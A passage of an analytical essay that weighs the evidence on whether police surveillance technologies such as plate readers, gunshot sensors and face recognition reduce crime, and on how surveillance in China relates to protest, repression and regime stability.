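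Another trial, published in 2013, compared officers who had readers with officers who made the same patrols and checked plates by hand. In the weeks after the patrols, drug crime fell on the routes with readers and rose by a similar amount on the other routes, so it had probably moved. Car theft fell only where officers had checked by hand, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. Piza concludes that field experiments consistently find that patrols with plate readers deter no more crime than other patrols. This is not surprising, since a thief who sees a police car usually can't tell whether it carries a reader.

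Plate readers could still help detectives, who can search the stored records to see where a car has been. In one large police agency that Piza cites, detectives documented using plate readers in only 5–7% of eligible investigations. The readers contributed to clearing about 19% of the cases with documented use, or about one in a hundred eligible investigations. Some detectives may have used the readers without documenting it, but the share of investigations the readers helped clear would have to be several times higher to change the agency's overall clearance rate much.

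### Fixed plate readers

Most new licence-plate readers are fixed to poles and cover one stretch of road all day, so the patrol experiments may not apply to them. Charlotte, North Carolina, installed a large network of fixed readers, and the police seemed to solve more car thefts and robberies where there were more readers, but after researchers accounted for differences between the cases, the improvement could have been due to chance. Atlantic City, New Jersey, put readers on every road into and out of the city. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell afterwards, but the city had started another crime-fighting programme in the same month.

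In August 2026 the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, published the largest study so far. They compared 216 American police agencies that installed their first Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023 with agencies of similar population that had none or had not installed them yet. The typical agency had six cameras after a month and 23 after a year. Flock supplied the installation dates but did not pay for the study, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

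Much of the criticism comes from *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (West, 2026). West works for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that wants to require police to get a warrant for most searches of plate records, but his main objections are based on the tables in the study he criticizes.

| Outcome in the first year | Estimated change | Before the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | 11% lower | Already falling for four months |
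| Vehicle thefts relative to other property crime | 5.2% lower | Similar to other agencies |
| Share of vehicle thefts leading to arrest | 15.9% higher | Already rising for three months |

If thefts were already falling faster than elsewhere, some of the 11% probably has another cause. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft, and they also consider pilot cameras and wrongly recorded dates as explanations for the early rise in arrests. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the fall in thefts, because agencies may have bought cameras after an unusually bad year, when thefts would probably have fallen anyway. Flock points out that thefts fell most in the places that had the most before, and takes this to mean that cameras help most where the problem is worst, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

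The 5.2% figure is probably the better guide, since it has no obvious earlier trend. If vehicle theft fell by 11% and its ratio to other property crime by only 5.2%, other property crime must have fallen by about 6% in the same places, though this is approximate because the two figures come from separate estimates. So about half the fall in vehicle theft may come from something that reduced property crime generally. But plate readers might also have prevented some other thefts, since burglars use cars too, in which case 5.2% would understate their effect.

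The increase in arrests is small in absolute terms. American police cleared 8.2% of reported vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023. An agency that started there and improved by 15.9% would clear 9.5%, or about 13 more for every thousand stolen cars. Thieves would have to be very sensitive to risk for that alone to deter a tenth of thefts, although arresting a few prolific thieves could have a larger effect. Recovered cars came back about 0.28 days sooner, but the cameras did not speed up recovery across all stolen cars.

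West thinks it is unrealistic to assign plate readers to police agencies at random. Randomising within one agency would be much easier. A city installing several hundred cameras over a year could draw lots to decide which areas get them first, at almost no cost.

### San Francisco and Atlanta

Car thefts in San Francisco were almost 59% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2022, and break-ins were more than 82% lower, according to an NPR analysis quoted in Slashdot's *San Francisco's Car Crime Has Plunged. How Much Credit Does Flock Deserve?* (2026). The police call plate readers "instrumental" in the decline, and the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, calls the city's new technology one of the most important factors.

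The timing doesn't fit very well. Police began installing Flock cameras in March 2024, but break-ins had started to fall sharply in September 2023, according to GrowSF's *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026). GrowSF, a local advocacy group, credits a campaign against organised crews and the people who bought stolen goods from them. The city had announced that campaign in late August 2023, when the police chief was still hoping to get plate readers. It used plain-clothes officers and bait cars, which police leave out for thieves and then watch. When the city had installed the first 100 of 400 plate readers, property crime was already 33% lower than a year before, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco's New Public Safety Camera Technology Delivering Early Results*.

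Car crime was also falling elsewhere. Vehicle thefts fell 27% in 2025 alone across the cities in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (2026). Thefts from vehicles fell 37% across California between 2022 and 2025, and 78% in San Francisco. By the ratio used for cameras, the city had about 65% fewer than if it had followed the state. So something local clearly mattered for break-ins, but it had started working before the cameras arrived. Plate readers may have helped to keep the numbers down afterwards. In one police case, a camera spotted a car linked to a burglary the day before, a drone followed it and filmed the suspects breaking into another vehicle, and officers arrested them. We can't tell from one case how many such arrests there were, or how many of those thieves the earlier campaign would have caught.

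The dispute in Atlanta is about solving crimes. Police there could view live or recorded pictures from about 3,300 cameras in November 2021 and 28,626 by July 2026. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) compared this growth with the clearance rates the police reported to the FBI.

| Crime | Cleared in 2021 | Cleared in 2025 |
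|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Aggravated assault | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| Robbery | 25.5% | 25.4% |
| Burglary | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Theft from a vehicle | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Most of the rates hardly changed. This is strong evidence that cameras don't transform detective work, but it can't rule out a modest benefit, because nobody knows what the rates would have been without them. The clearance rate for vehicle theft fell to 3.9% in 2024, when thieves were exploiting a weakness in Kia cars, and then recovered. With only a hundred homicides a year, chance alone can easily move the homicide clearance rate by five percentage points.

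The police chief gave a much higher homicide clearance rate for 2025, 77.55%, and the department did not explain the difference. That rate is 76 out of 98, while the FBI's 48.0% is 47 out of 98, so the two counts may differ by 29 cases. Flock's chief executive has said that one Atlanta detective solved 35 homicides in a year using Flock. If the FBI's count is right, that detective would account for about three-quarters of the homicides the city cleared. Either the FBI data are missing many cases or the claim counts every case in which the detective consulted the system.

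### Gunshot sensors and real-time crime centres

Chicago first tried gunshot sensors in 2012 over about three square miles, and by 2018 they covered about 136. Because the city expanded coverage in phases, researchers could compare each police district that got sensors with a mix of districts that had none, weighted to match its earlier trends. The sensors had no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, serious gun crime or the number of people calling to report shots, though police did recover more guns. At the advertised price, the system cost Chicago between $8.8 million and $12.3 million a year, and in February 2024 the mayor announced that the city would stop using it.

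Neither gunshot sensors nor cameras, alone or together, made the Chicago police more likely to clear a shooting. *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance* (Piza, Connealy and colleagues, 2025) compared shootings in places covered by sensors, cameras or both with similar shootings elsewhere.

The same study had more encouraging results for real-time crime centres, the police units that combine camera, licence-plate and sensor data to direct patrols and investigations. Non-fatal shootings were 19% to 24% more likely to be cleared if they happened in a district with an active centre. These are relative increases, so if police would otherwise clear ten such shootings in a hundred, they would clear about twelve with a centre. There was no such difference for fatal shootings.

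This result is weaker than it looks, because the study was not designed to test the centres. The researchers balanced their comparison groups for sensors and cameras, and included the centres only as a control variable, to hold their effect constant. Chicago also opened its first centres in very violent districts in 2017, after a year of exceptional violence, and those districts may have been receiving other help. Piza cites two further Chicago studies. One found 3–17% less crime across ten serious categories after centres opened, and the other found that clearance rates for violent crime rose by about 5%. It is also hard in both studies to separate the effect of the centres from that of everything else the city was doing about violence.

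Still, the pattern matches the evidence on ordinary cameras, which work better when someone watches them and can send help. A centre may help because its analysts look at the data or because commanders give it officers to send. As with cameras, AI could cheaply replace the analysts but not the officers.

Centres are too rare to explain much of the national fall in homicide. About 300 of roughly 18,000 police agencies, or under 2%, had one by 2025, whereas 22% had plate readers. Piza notes that 25 of the 40 large cities in one dataset have centres, and that homicide fell in 17 of those 25 between 2019 and 2025. That means little without the same count for the 15 cities that have no centre.

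### Face recognition and violent crime in American cities

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) makes the most striking claim for any of these technologies. It covers 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and uses difference-in-differences, relying on the different times at which police adopted face recognition. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and felony violence, and with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. Cities that adopted early saw larger reductions, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefits grow over time. Their tests suggested that adopters and other cities had followed similar trends before adoption.

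The software seems unlikely to have caused these reductions, at least in the early years. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the share of searches that failed to find a person who was in the database fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, and those tests mostly used good photographs. Blurred pictures from shop and street cameras were much harder to match. So the cities with the largest reductions had started with the worst software. Early adopters could have gained from years of practice and later upgrades, but then most of their improvement should have come after about 2014, when the software became much better. The researchers could check the timing with their existing data.

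Police may also have used the software too rarely to affect a city's murder rate. Detroit, which has had it since 2017, ran nine searches in 2025, down 91% from 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. Even if a quarter had each led to an arrest, that would be 25 arrests in a city with thousands of violent crimes a year.

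More likely, adopters differed from other cities. Agencies that bought Flock cameras tended to serve bigger populations with more crime, and the first police departments to buy face recognition were probably also unusual. The method accounts for lasting differences between cities, such as poverty, but not for other changes that happened at about the same time. A department that bought face recognition in 2005 may have hired crime analysts and expanded its DNA testing in the same few years. Homicide had also fallen a long way in many big cities since the 1990s for reasons unrelated to face recognition.

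A student thesis by Gao looked at Chicago after its police adopted face recognition in 2013. Vehicle theft was lower when the technology was in use, but there was no such relationship for homicide, assault, robbery or four other types of crime. With eight types tested, there is about one chance in three that at least one would show a relationship at the usual 5% threshold by luck (if the tests were independent). The vehicle theft result is also odd because the thief's face often isn't on camera. Results from one city can't refute a study of 268 cities, but these don't support the claim that face recognition reduces murder.

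### London's fixed cameras and the railway trial

Live facial recognition should be more likely to affect crime than occasional database searches, because it finds wanted people in the places where they might offend next. In the Metropolitan Police's six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, over 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest per 2,700 faces, similar to the force's rate across London. One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, went to prison for two years.

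The force also reported that crime in the area fell. To tell whether the cameras caused the fall, one would have to compare it with the change in similar town centres without cameras, and even that would not separate the cameras' effect from that of the officers who waited nearby to make the arrests.

The British Transport Police began a trial of automated recognition at London stations in February 2026, due to run until November. By 18 August the system had produced no confirmed matches, according to *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026). Without the software's help, officers made 13 arrests during the operations, for theft and public order offences among others, and found four people wanted by other forces. The force also said that crime fell during the operations, which it attributed to the wider policing activity and the extra officers. If crime can fall when the software finds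 nobody, a similar fall in Croydon is weak evidence that the software works.

A fairer test would send the same number of officers to the same street every week and draw lots each morning to decide whether the system is switched on. Signs would tell the public that the system might be on. After a few months, the difference in arrests between days with the system on and days with it off would show how many extra wanted people the software finds. Any effect on crime would take longer to measure, since removing offenders from an area on a day when the system is on may also reduce crime there on days when it is off.

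### How rare the wanted people are

The transport police put only people linked to serious offences, such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault, on their watchlist, and set a high threshold to avoid mistakes. Both choices reduce the number of correct alerts. If one person on such a list walked past for every million faces on average, a system that detects 90% of them would find nobody in about four out of ten trials of that size. So the result shows how little this kind of search may produce, but not that the software was faulty.

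The rarity of wanted people also limits how far an officer can trust an alert, as rarity does when software searches for unknown dissidents. Suppose a system scans a million faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people. It detects 90% of them and raises one false alert for every 10,000 other faces. It will produce 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so an alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If only ten wanted people are in the crowd, the system will, with the same accuracy, produce nine correct alerts and still about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve will be right.

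London's false alert rate is far lower. The Metropolitan Police reported about ten false alerts in a year when its cameras scanned some three million faces, or one for every 300,000. The table shows the difference this makes, assuming a 90% detection rate throughout.

| Wanted people per million faces | False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
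| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 1 in 300,000 | 90 | 3 | 96% |
| 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 9 | 3 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.9 | 3 | 21% |

London's cameras also raise many correct alerts, roughly 700 or 800 per million faces, because the watchlist includes people wanted for a wide range of offences and people under court orders. The breadth of the list, which civil liberties critics object to, is therefore a large part of why nearly all the alerts are correct, as the police boast. If the Met cut its list to a few dozen of the most dangerous people, it would make fewer checks on minor offenders, but a larger share of its alerts would be wrong unless the shorter list also greatly reduced the false alert rate, which it might.

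A police force that raises its recognition system's match threshold will record fewer false alerts, but nobody will notice the wanted people the system misses, because the force can't count them.

### Who bears the errors

The gap the National Physical Laboratory found between Black women and white people at a low threshold fits older findings. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, while some of the most accurate showed little difference. So police can shrink the gap by choosing better software as well as by setting a stricter threshold.

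Even if face recognition were equally accurate for every group, its errors would fall unequally if the cameras were concentrated in some neighbourhoods. Suppose a fifth of a city's residents are Black, but half the faces scanned are Black because of where police put the cameras. With the same error rate for everyone, a Black resident would be four times as likely as any other resident to set off a false alert. Keener, Finn and Baird (2026), in *Surveillance Inequality*, found that plate readers in the Hampton Roads area of Virginia were concentrated in predominantly Black and high-poverty neighbourhoods. Police could reply that they put cameras where there is most crime, which may be a good reason. Residents there still get most of the mistaken stops, though they would also get most of the benefit if the cameras worked.

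Evidence on whether face recognition widens racial disparities in arrests is mixed. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues compared arrests in 1,136 American cities in 2016, weighting the data to make cities with and without the technology more alike. Where police used face recognition, they arrested more Black people and fewer white people. Because the comparison covers a single year, it can't show whether the disparity existed before police adopted the software. The study of 268 cities, which followed them over time, found no such disparity, but it looked only at arrests for violent offences.

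The best-known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition come from searches run after a crime, not from live cameras. Such a search returns the most similar faces whether or not the culprit is in the database, and among millions of faces, some innocent person will usually look a lot like him. The police may then show that person's photograph to a witness, who is quite likely to pick it because the software chose it for its resemblance. The witness's choice then seems to confirm the software's match, although both come from the same resemblance.

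In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software matched a poor image from a shop camera with an old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out. In 2023 they wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Three such misidentifications led to lawsuits against the city. A settlement in 2024 brought stricter rules that bar officers from arresting someone because of a match alone, and searches have since become very rare. If those rules caused the drop, either Detroit is leaving some crimes unsolved or most of its earlier searches were of little use. Comparing the change in its clearance rates with the change in similar cities would help to show which.

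A live alert is easier to check because the person is standing there, and London's police usually resolve a mistake in a minute or two. But checks sometimes fail. Big Brother Watch cites the case of a man whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match.

Plate readers have led to similar mistakes, only some of which the software caused. The Institute for Justice has documented at least 31 innocent drivers whom police stopped after errors involving plate readers, some of them at gunpoint. Cameras misread the plate in only about a third of these cases. In most of the others, an officer typed in the wrong information or misunderstood the result. In September 2025 a camera in Bow Mar, Colorado, correctly recorded a truck like Chrisanna Elser's driving through town at about the time someone stole a parcel. An officer treated that as proof, issued her a summons and declined to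 look at footage she offered in her defence. She spent two weeks gathering evidence before the department dropped the case.

The 31 cases are only those that a campaigning law firm could find, so comparing them with the roughly 20 billion scans that Flock's cameras make each month probably understates how common such errors are. The count would probably not include a driver whom officers released with an apology after ten minutes.

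## Surveillance, protest and repression in China

Researchers can use China to study whether surveillance helps a government stay in power, a question that research on cameras and crime can't answer. China's roughly 3,000 counties got their surveillance systems at different times, so researchers can compare places that share a national government, ruling party, legal system and economy.

### The Golden Shield

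China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998. Its first phase, which ended in 2005, gave local police databases of residents, a separate list of people they considered a threat to stability, and ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. A local official in Sichuan said in an interview that the system alerted local police if a petitioner (someone who takes a complaint to higher authorities) on the list booked a ticket to Beijing, and the police sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

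Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* uses the project to test a theory about how dictators choose between arresting opponents and buying support. Suppose a county has 1,000 discontented people, of whom 20 would organise a protest and the rest would only join one. If officials don't know who the 20 are, they can build a better clinic for everybody, which won't satisfy the 20 but may keep the other 980 at home. Arresting all 1,000 would damage the economy and anger everyone else. Once surveillance identifies the 20, arresting them is cheaper than building the clinic. Bribing them would be expensive, and either side could go back on the deal.

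So better information should lead to more arrests of selected people and less spending on things that benefit everyone. If this is right, surveillance makes life worse even for people who would never protest. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that can't fund themselves with oil or similar income.

To test the first prediction, Xu compared county budgets from 1994 to 2007. In 2006 the ministry commended about 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, for completing the first phase. Xu treated their counties as having the system by the end of 2005 and compared them with counties in the other 280 prefectures. Counties with the system spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they would have if their spending had followed the trend elsewhere. This excludes the cost of the system, most of which the central government paid.

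The 11.6% estimate comes from difference-in-differences. Xu also compared counties with similar spending the year before, and got 3.6%. If either method's assumptions hold, the true figure should lie between these two estimates. A third method, which gives more weight to comparison counties with similar earlier trends, produced 6.9%.

The budget evidence has some weaknesses. The data cover only two years after the first phase ended, and the gap opened mainly in 2007. The ministry was also rewarding keen police forces, whose budgets might have grown faster anyway. And police may have spent some of the money on fighting ordinary crime. Xu replies that Chinese police have better training and equipment for controlling protests than for fighting crime, but that doesn't show how they spent this money.

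About 660 pilot counties and city districts across every province completed their camera systems in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu matched these places with 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017, listed in a database that a US congressional commission compiles from human rights groups' lists. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more activists a year than it otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.13 for all counties. That is a large relative increase, but only about 63 extra recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. The real number is surely higher, since many detentions never reach a foreign database.

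Missing cases could bias the estimate if the share of detentions that become known changed at different rates in different places. The early pilots were whole cities, where smartphones and contact with activists abroad may have spread sooner. If so, part of the increase could come from better reporting. Without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, the most repressive places, the estimate was still between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the method.

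By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than other counties. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance, but the data can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to a ruler, because in the second case the technology has stopped working.

### Less welfare, or more cities?

Xu's results on public spending are the most original part of the study but the least certain. The table gives the estimated differences for counties that completed the first phase.

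| Yearly spending per county | Difference from the trend elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Police, prosecutors and courts | 28.8 million yuan more |
| Welfare | 30.7 million yuan less |
| Agriculture | 9.9 million yuan less |
| Education | 4.3 million yuan less, not significant |

Welfare spending in these counties still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall across the three kinds of public spending is more than one and a half times the extra money for security, so Xu argues that officials were not simply shifting money to security. The figures are in yuan, not percentages, so a few rich counties could account for much of these differences.

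Compared with the trend in other counties, counties in the camera pilots had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and produced 4.7% less grain and about 11% less oil crops. There was no clear effect on welfare centres or the number of schoolchildren. Xu takes the smaller harvests as a sign that local governments were supporting farmers less. But there is no obvious way for street cameras to reduce a grain harvest, and the same pattern would appear in a county that was turning farmland into suburbs. Xu controlled for population, land area and the size of local industry, which only partly rules out that explanation. The evidence that surveillance increased repression is considerably stronger than the evidence that it reduced welfare.

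### Protest and face recognition

Xu didn't measure protest, so the study can't show whether the extra arrests reduced it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues did try to measure it. The four economists took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. Only about a quarter were protests, such as demonstrations and hunger strikes. The rest were demands for things such as aid or a change of policy, and threats of actions such as a boycott.

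They then searched nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police or other security agencies bought from one of 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province bought a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, roughly the province's whole population.

Security agencies bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) went with an increase of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, so the agencies were mostly reacting to it, not preparing for it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

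Local governments in four provinces, Beijing and Tianjin also spent more on digital surveillance after a lot of protest, according to other records that use social media posts instead of news reports to identify protests. Violent protests led to significantly higher spending, but the protesters' demands made no significant difference. This makes sense because Chinese officials who let serious disorder break out can lose a promotion, whatever else they have achieved.

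### Using the weather

Police buy face recognition where there is unrest, so comparing protest in places with and without it would make the technology appear to cause protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but was unrelated to what the police had bought.

1. They collected 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and thunder, for each of China's 344 prefectures.
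2. They used a statistical method that tries many combinations of these and keeps the ones that best predict unrest. It also took account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, since good weather won't bring people out if nobody is in the mood to protest.
3. This gave each prefecture a score for how much unrest to expect in each quarter.
4. They checked whether the same score led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more face recognition.

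Unrest rose less with the score in prefectures that had bought more. In a prefecture with average past purchases, a rise of one standard deviation in the score went with about 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where past purchases were one standard deviation above average, the increase in unrest was about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. Where police had bought a lot of both face recognition and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no difference. Research on crime similarly found that cameras achieved little unless somebody was watching them.

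The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from almost no reduction to about half. It also measures how much purchases dampened unrest in periods when the weather favoured it, not overall. MIT's press office wrote in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the government had succeeded in limiting protest, but added that the economists couldn't directly estimate the effect. In periods with average weather, unrest was almost the same whether a prefecture had bought a lot of the technology or a little. That comparison probably understates the technology's effect, since the police bought more where they expected trouble, but it is a reason not to conclude that the technology cut protest in China by a quarter.

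Police departments also hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits were desk officers rather than patrol officers. This is some of the best evidence that AI can replace people in surveillance work. But it covers only new police recruits. Pei's millions of informants are not on the police payroll, so a prefecture could hire fewer officers and still use just as many people for surveillance.

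### How far to trust the result

The unrest figures are the obvious weakness. Software compiled them from news reports, and the state controls the Chinese press. If the police forces that bought face recognition also got better at keeping unrest out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if actual unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, that their totals closely match those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors presumably treat differently. These answers are reasonable, but none is a test of whether reporting changed in the places that bought the technology.

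The paper's summary statistics give an average of 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter, which would add up to nearly 20,000 events, about twice the stated total. The paper may count some events in more than one place. The standard deviation is 18.5, so a few prefectures must have had very high counts while most had few or none. A handful of cities that journalists cover closely could have a large influence on the result.

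A more serious problem is that officials who are worried about unrest may also arrest organisers, recruit informants, delete posts and pay off some complainants in the same months that they order software. The economists tested some alternative explanations. Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and state banks had no significant effect, so the result doesn't simply reflect local governments that like new technology. Controlling for police hiring hardly changed the estimate. But an energetic security chief would probably buy more face recognition and recruit more informants, and neither test would account for the informants.

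They also checked whether past unrest could explain the pattern, for instance because people were tired or frightened after an earlier crackdown, and found no sign that it did. But this check used only the previous quarter's unrest, whereas the stock of face recognition built up over years. A check using several years of past unrest would be more convincing.

The study gives fairly good evidence that prefectures which invested heavily in surveillance had smaller outbreaks of unrest, and weaker evidence that face recognition was the reason. Xu's results raise the same doubt, because spending on the security system as a whole rose after the Golden Shield arrived. If AI works as part of a wider security system, a government that buys only the software may benefit much less.

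### What the firms gained

Beraja and colleagues also found that political control helped the technology develop. Firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms also became more likely to start exporting.

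To check that this wasn't a benefit of government contracts in general, the economists compared these firms with firms that won contracts from other agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. The security contracts still led to more software. The economists attribute this to police contracts giving firms money and access to huge amounts of data, such as video of faces, which they can use to improve products for shops and offices. They found no sign that firms without contracts suffered.

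The economists call this an "AI-tocracy", in which a regime buys technology to control unrest, its purchases improve the technology, and the better technology strengthens the regime. Each half of this cycle has some support, but nobody has measured the whole cycle. The number of registered products is a rough measure of innovation, although the finding held when the economists counted only new products and major upgrades. They don't know whether the money and engineers would have produced something more useful in another field.

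### Language models

The data in these studies end in 2017 and 2020, when software could recognise a face but couldn't reliably understand a complaint. Chinese police and censors can now use language models, often without needing to pay a surveillance company to develop them. DeepSeek, the Chinese firm that released a powerful free model in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund. Within weeks, police forces in several Chinese cities announced that they were using DeepSeek, for instance to help with paperwork.

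A leaked dataset that came to light in March 2025 shows in more detail what censors want. It contained about 133,000 pieces of Chinese text, some as recent as December 2024, for a language model to sort by political sensitivity. The instructions gave high priority to subjects such as pollution, food safety scandals and labour disputes. One text was a business owner's complaint about corrupt local police. Nobody has established who built the system or how well it worked, but it was clearly designed to find ordinary grievances that might bring people together, not only banned phrases. Yang found that older censorship software struggled with unfamiliar expressions, which a system like this should handle better.

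The trade in such tools also extends beyond China. In February 2025 OpenAI closed the accounts of users who had asked ChatGPT to help write code and sales pitches for a tool that monitored Western social media for calls to protest against China.

This evidence shows that officials want language models and have started to use them, but it doesn't show any effect on protest. Xu's method could measure such an effect if some counties adopted the models years before others. If they all adopted them within a few months, there would be no comparison group, and researchers might have to compare police forces by how heavily they used the models.

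Freedom House, an American pro-democracy organisation, counted about 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2025, around 45% more than a year earlier. Many involved workers who were owed wages or people who had paid for flats that were still unfinished. The increase may partly reflect better counting. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that surveillance already stops most local protest before it starts. It fits better with Pei's warning that a long economic slump could strain the system. But there might have been far more protests without surveillance, or officials may tolerate protests about wages and save their effort for organisers with political aims.

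### What people think once they know

Surveillance is less likely to provoke protest if people approve of it, and most Chinese people tell researchers that they approve, at least of cameras. In the spring of 2023 Chen and Zhan asked 2,133 internet users to rate four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). They told all the participants about the benefits for public safety and pandemic control. Some also read that the state could monitor everyone's daily activities and had used the technology against people it saw as a threat, with examples from Chinese state media.

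| Kind of surveillance | Average support | Change after reading about monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Tracking a phone's location | about 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases | about 2.2 | −0.22 |

People who had read about repression still clearly supported street cameras, so the government probably doesn't need to hide its cameras to keep them popular. It has more reason to be discreet about monitoring phones. Support for tracking phones' locations was weaker and fell the most, and on average people opposed the analysis of their messages, searches and purchases. Most of those surveyed were young, and many older people may see this differently.

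The social credit system, a collection of national and local schemes that reward or punish people and companies for their conduct, shows how the state maintains this support. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) studied 750 students in three regions and told some of them how the government could use the system for repression. Support fell by 12%, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. Telling students that the system helped to keep order did not raise support, perhaps because they had already heard this many times. Only 2.8% of 650 state media reports about the system included anything negative.

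*Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) describes similar experiments in Russia, Turkey, Germany, Estonia and the United States. As in China, people in both democracies and dictatorships became less supportive of digital tools when they learned how governments might misuse them. Unlike journalists in Estonia, however, Chinese journalists usually can't publish such information.

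People may hide their opinions from researchers as well as from the police. In 2023, 4,507 people in mainland China answered questions about a fictional character living under digital surveillance or censorship, and then about their own government's practices. They were about 5% more positive about the real government than about the story. They may have been careful, or they may have found ways to justify what they lived with. The gap suggests a modest exaggeration of support, though someone who was really afraid might have been just as careful about the story.

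Software also seems to cause less resentment than human informers. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, surveyed over 500 students at two universities and found that both kinds of surveillance discouraged them from taking part in civic life, but that digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in one another and to their view of the regime. Xu found a similar pattern in a national survey after the 2015 chemical warehouse explosions in Tianjin, which led the government to step up digital surveillance and repression. If this holds generally, cameras and software give a ruler most of the deterrence that informers provided, with less loss of goodwill.

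### From counties to the national regime

A local study can miss the most important effects of surveillance. Difference-in-differences removes any change that is uniform across the country, so if national censorship made every county quieter by the same amount, Xu's method would show no effect, however much the censorship helped the party. A local study can also find a reduction in protest that adds nothing to the party's security, because surveillance in one prefecture might simply push protest into the next or make people wait for a better moment.

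Most of the unrest in these data also didn't threaten the regime. Workers who want their wages often appeal to Beijing against a local employer or mayor. Stopping them protects a county official's career, but it could leave the leadership less aware of problems that later become national. Neither study has data on the elite, so neither can show whether surveillance helps a leader detect a plot among his generals or survive a disputed succession. Xu thinks dictators with good digital surveillance will depend less on soldiers and so face a lower risk of a military takeover, but presents this as a question for future research. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

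The protests against Covid controls in November 2022 show how much local data can leave out. They began after a deadly fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang and one of the most heavily monitored cities in the world, and spread to Shanghai, Beijing and many other places within days. Surveillance failed to prevent the protests, but it helped police to trace some of the participants afterwards, reportedly by checking whose phones had been nearby. Within two weeks the government had dropped most of its Covid controls, giving the protesters much of what they had asked for, and the party stayed in power.

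## Surveillance and the survival of authoritarian regimes elsewhere

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, so comparing Chinese counties can't show whether surveillance makes a regime less likely to fall. Researchers have to compare dictatorships with one another or follow each one over time. By the usual count, about 60 exist in any year and only two or three of them fall, so the estimates are rough.

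### Digital repression, protest and collapse

Digital repression means using digital tools such as monitoring, censorship and shutdowns to keep political control. Frantz and colleagues measured it with ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in which experts on each country score its government on a long list of questions. They combined six of the scores into one index:

- how thoroughly the government monitors political content on social media
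- how much of that content it censors
- how often it shuts down social media
- how often it shuts down the internet
- how often it blocks websites for political reasons
- how many people use social media platforms that the government controls

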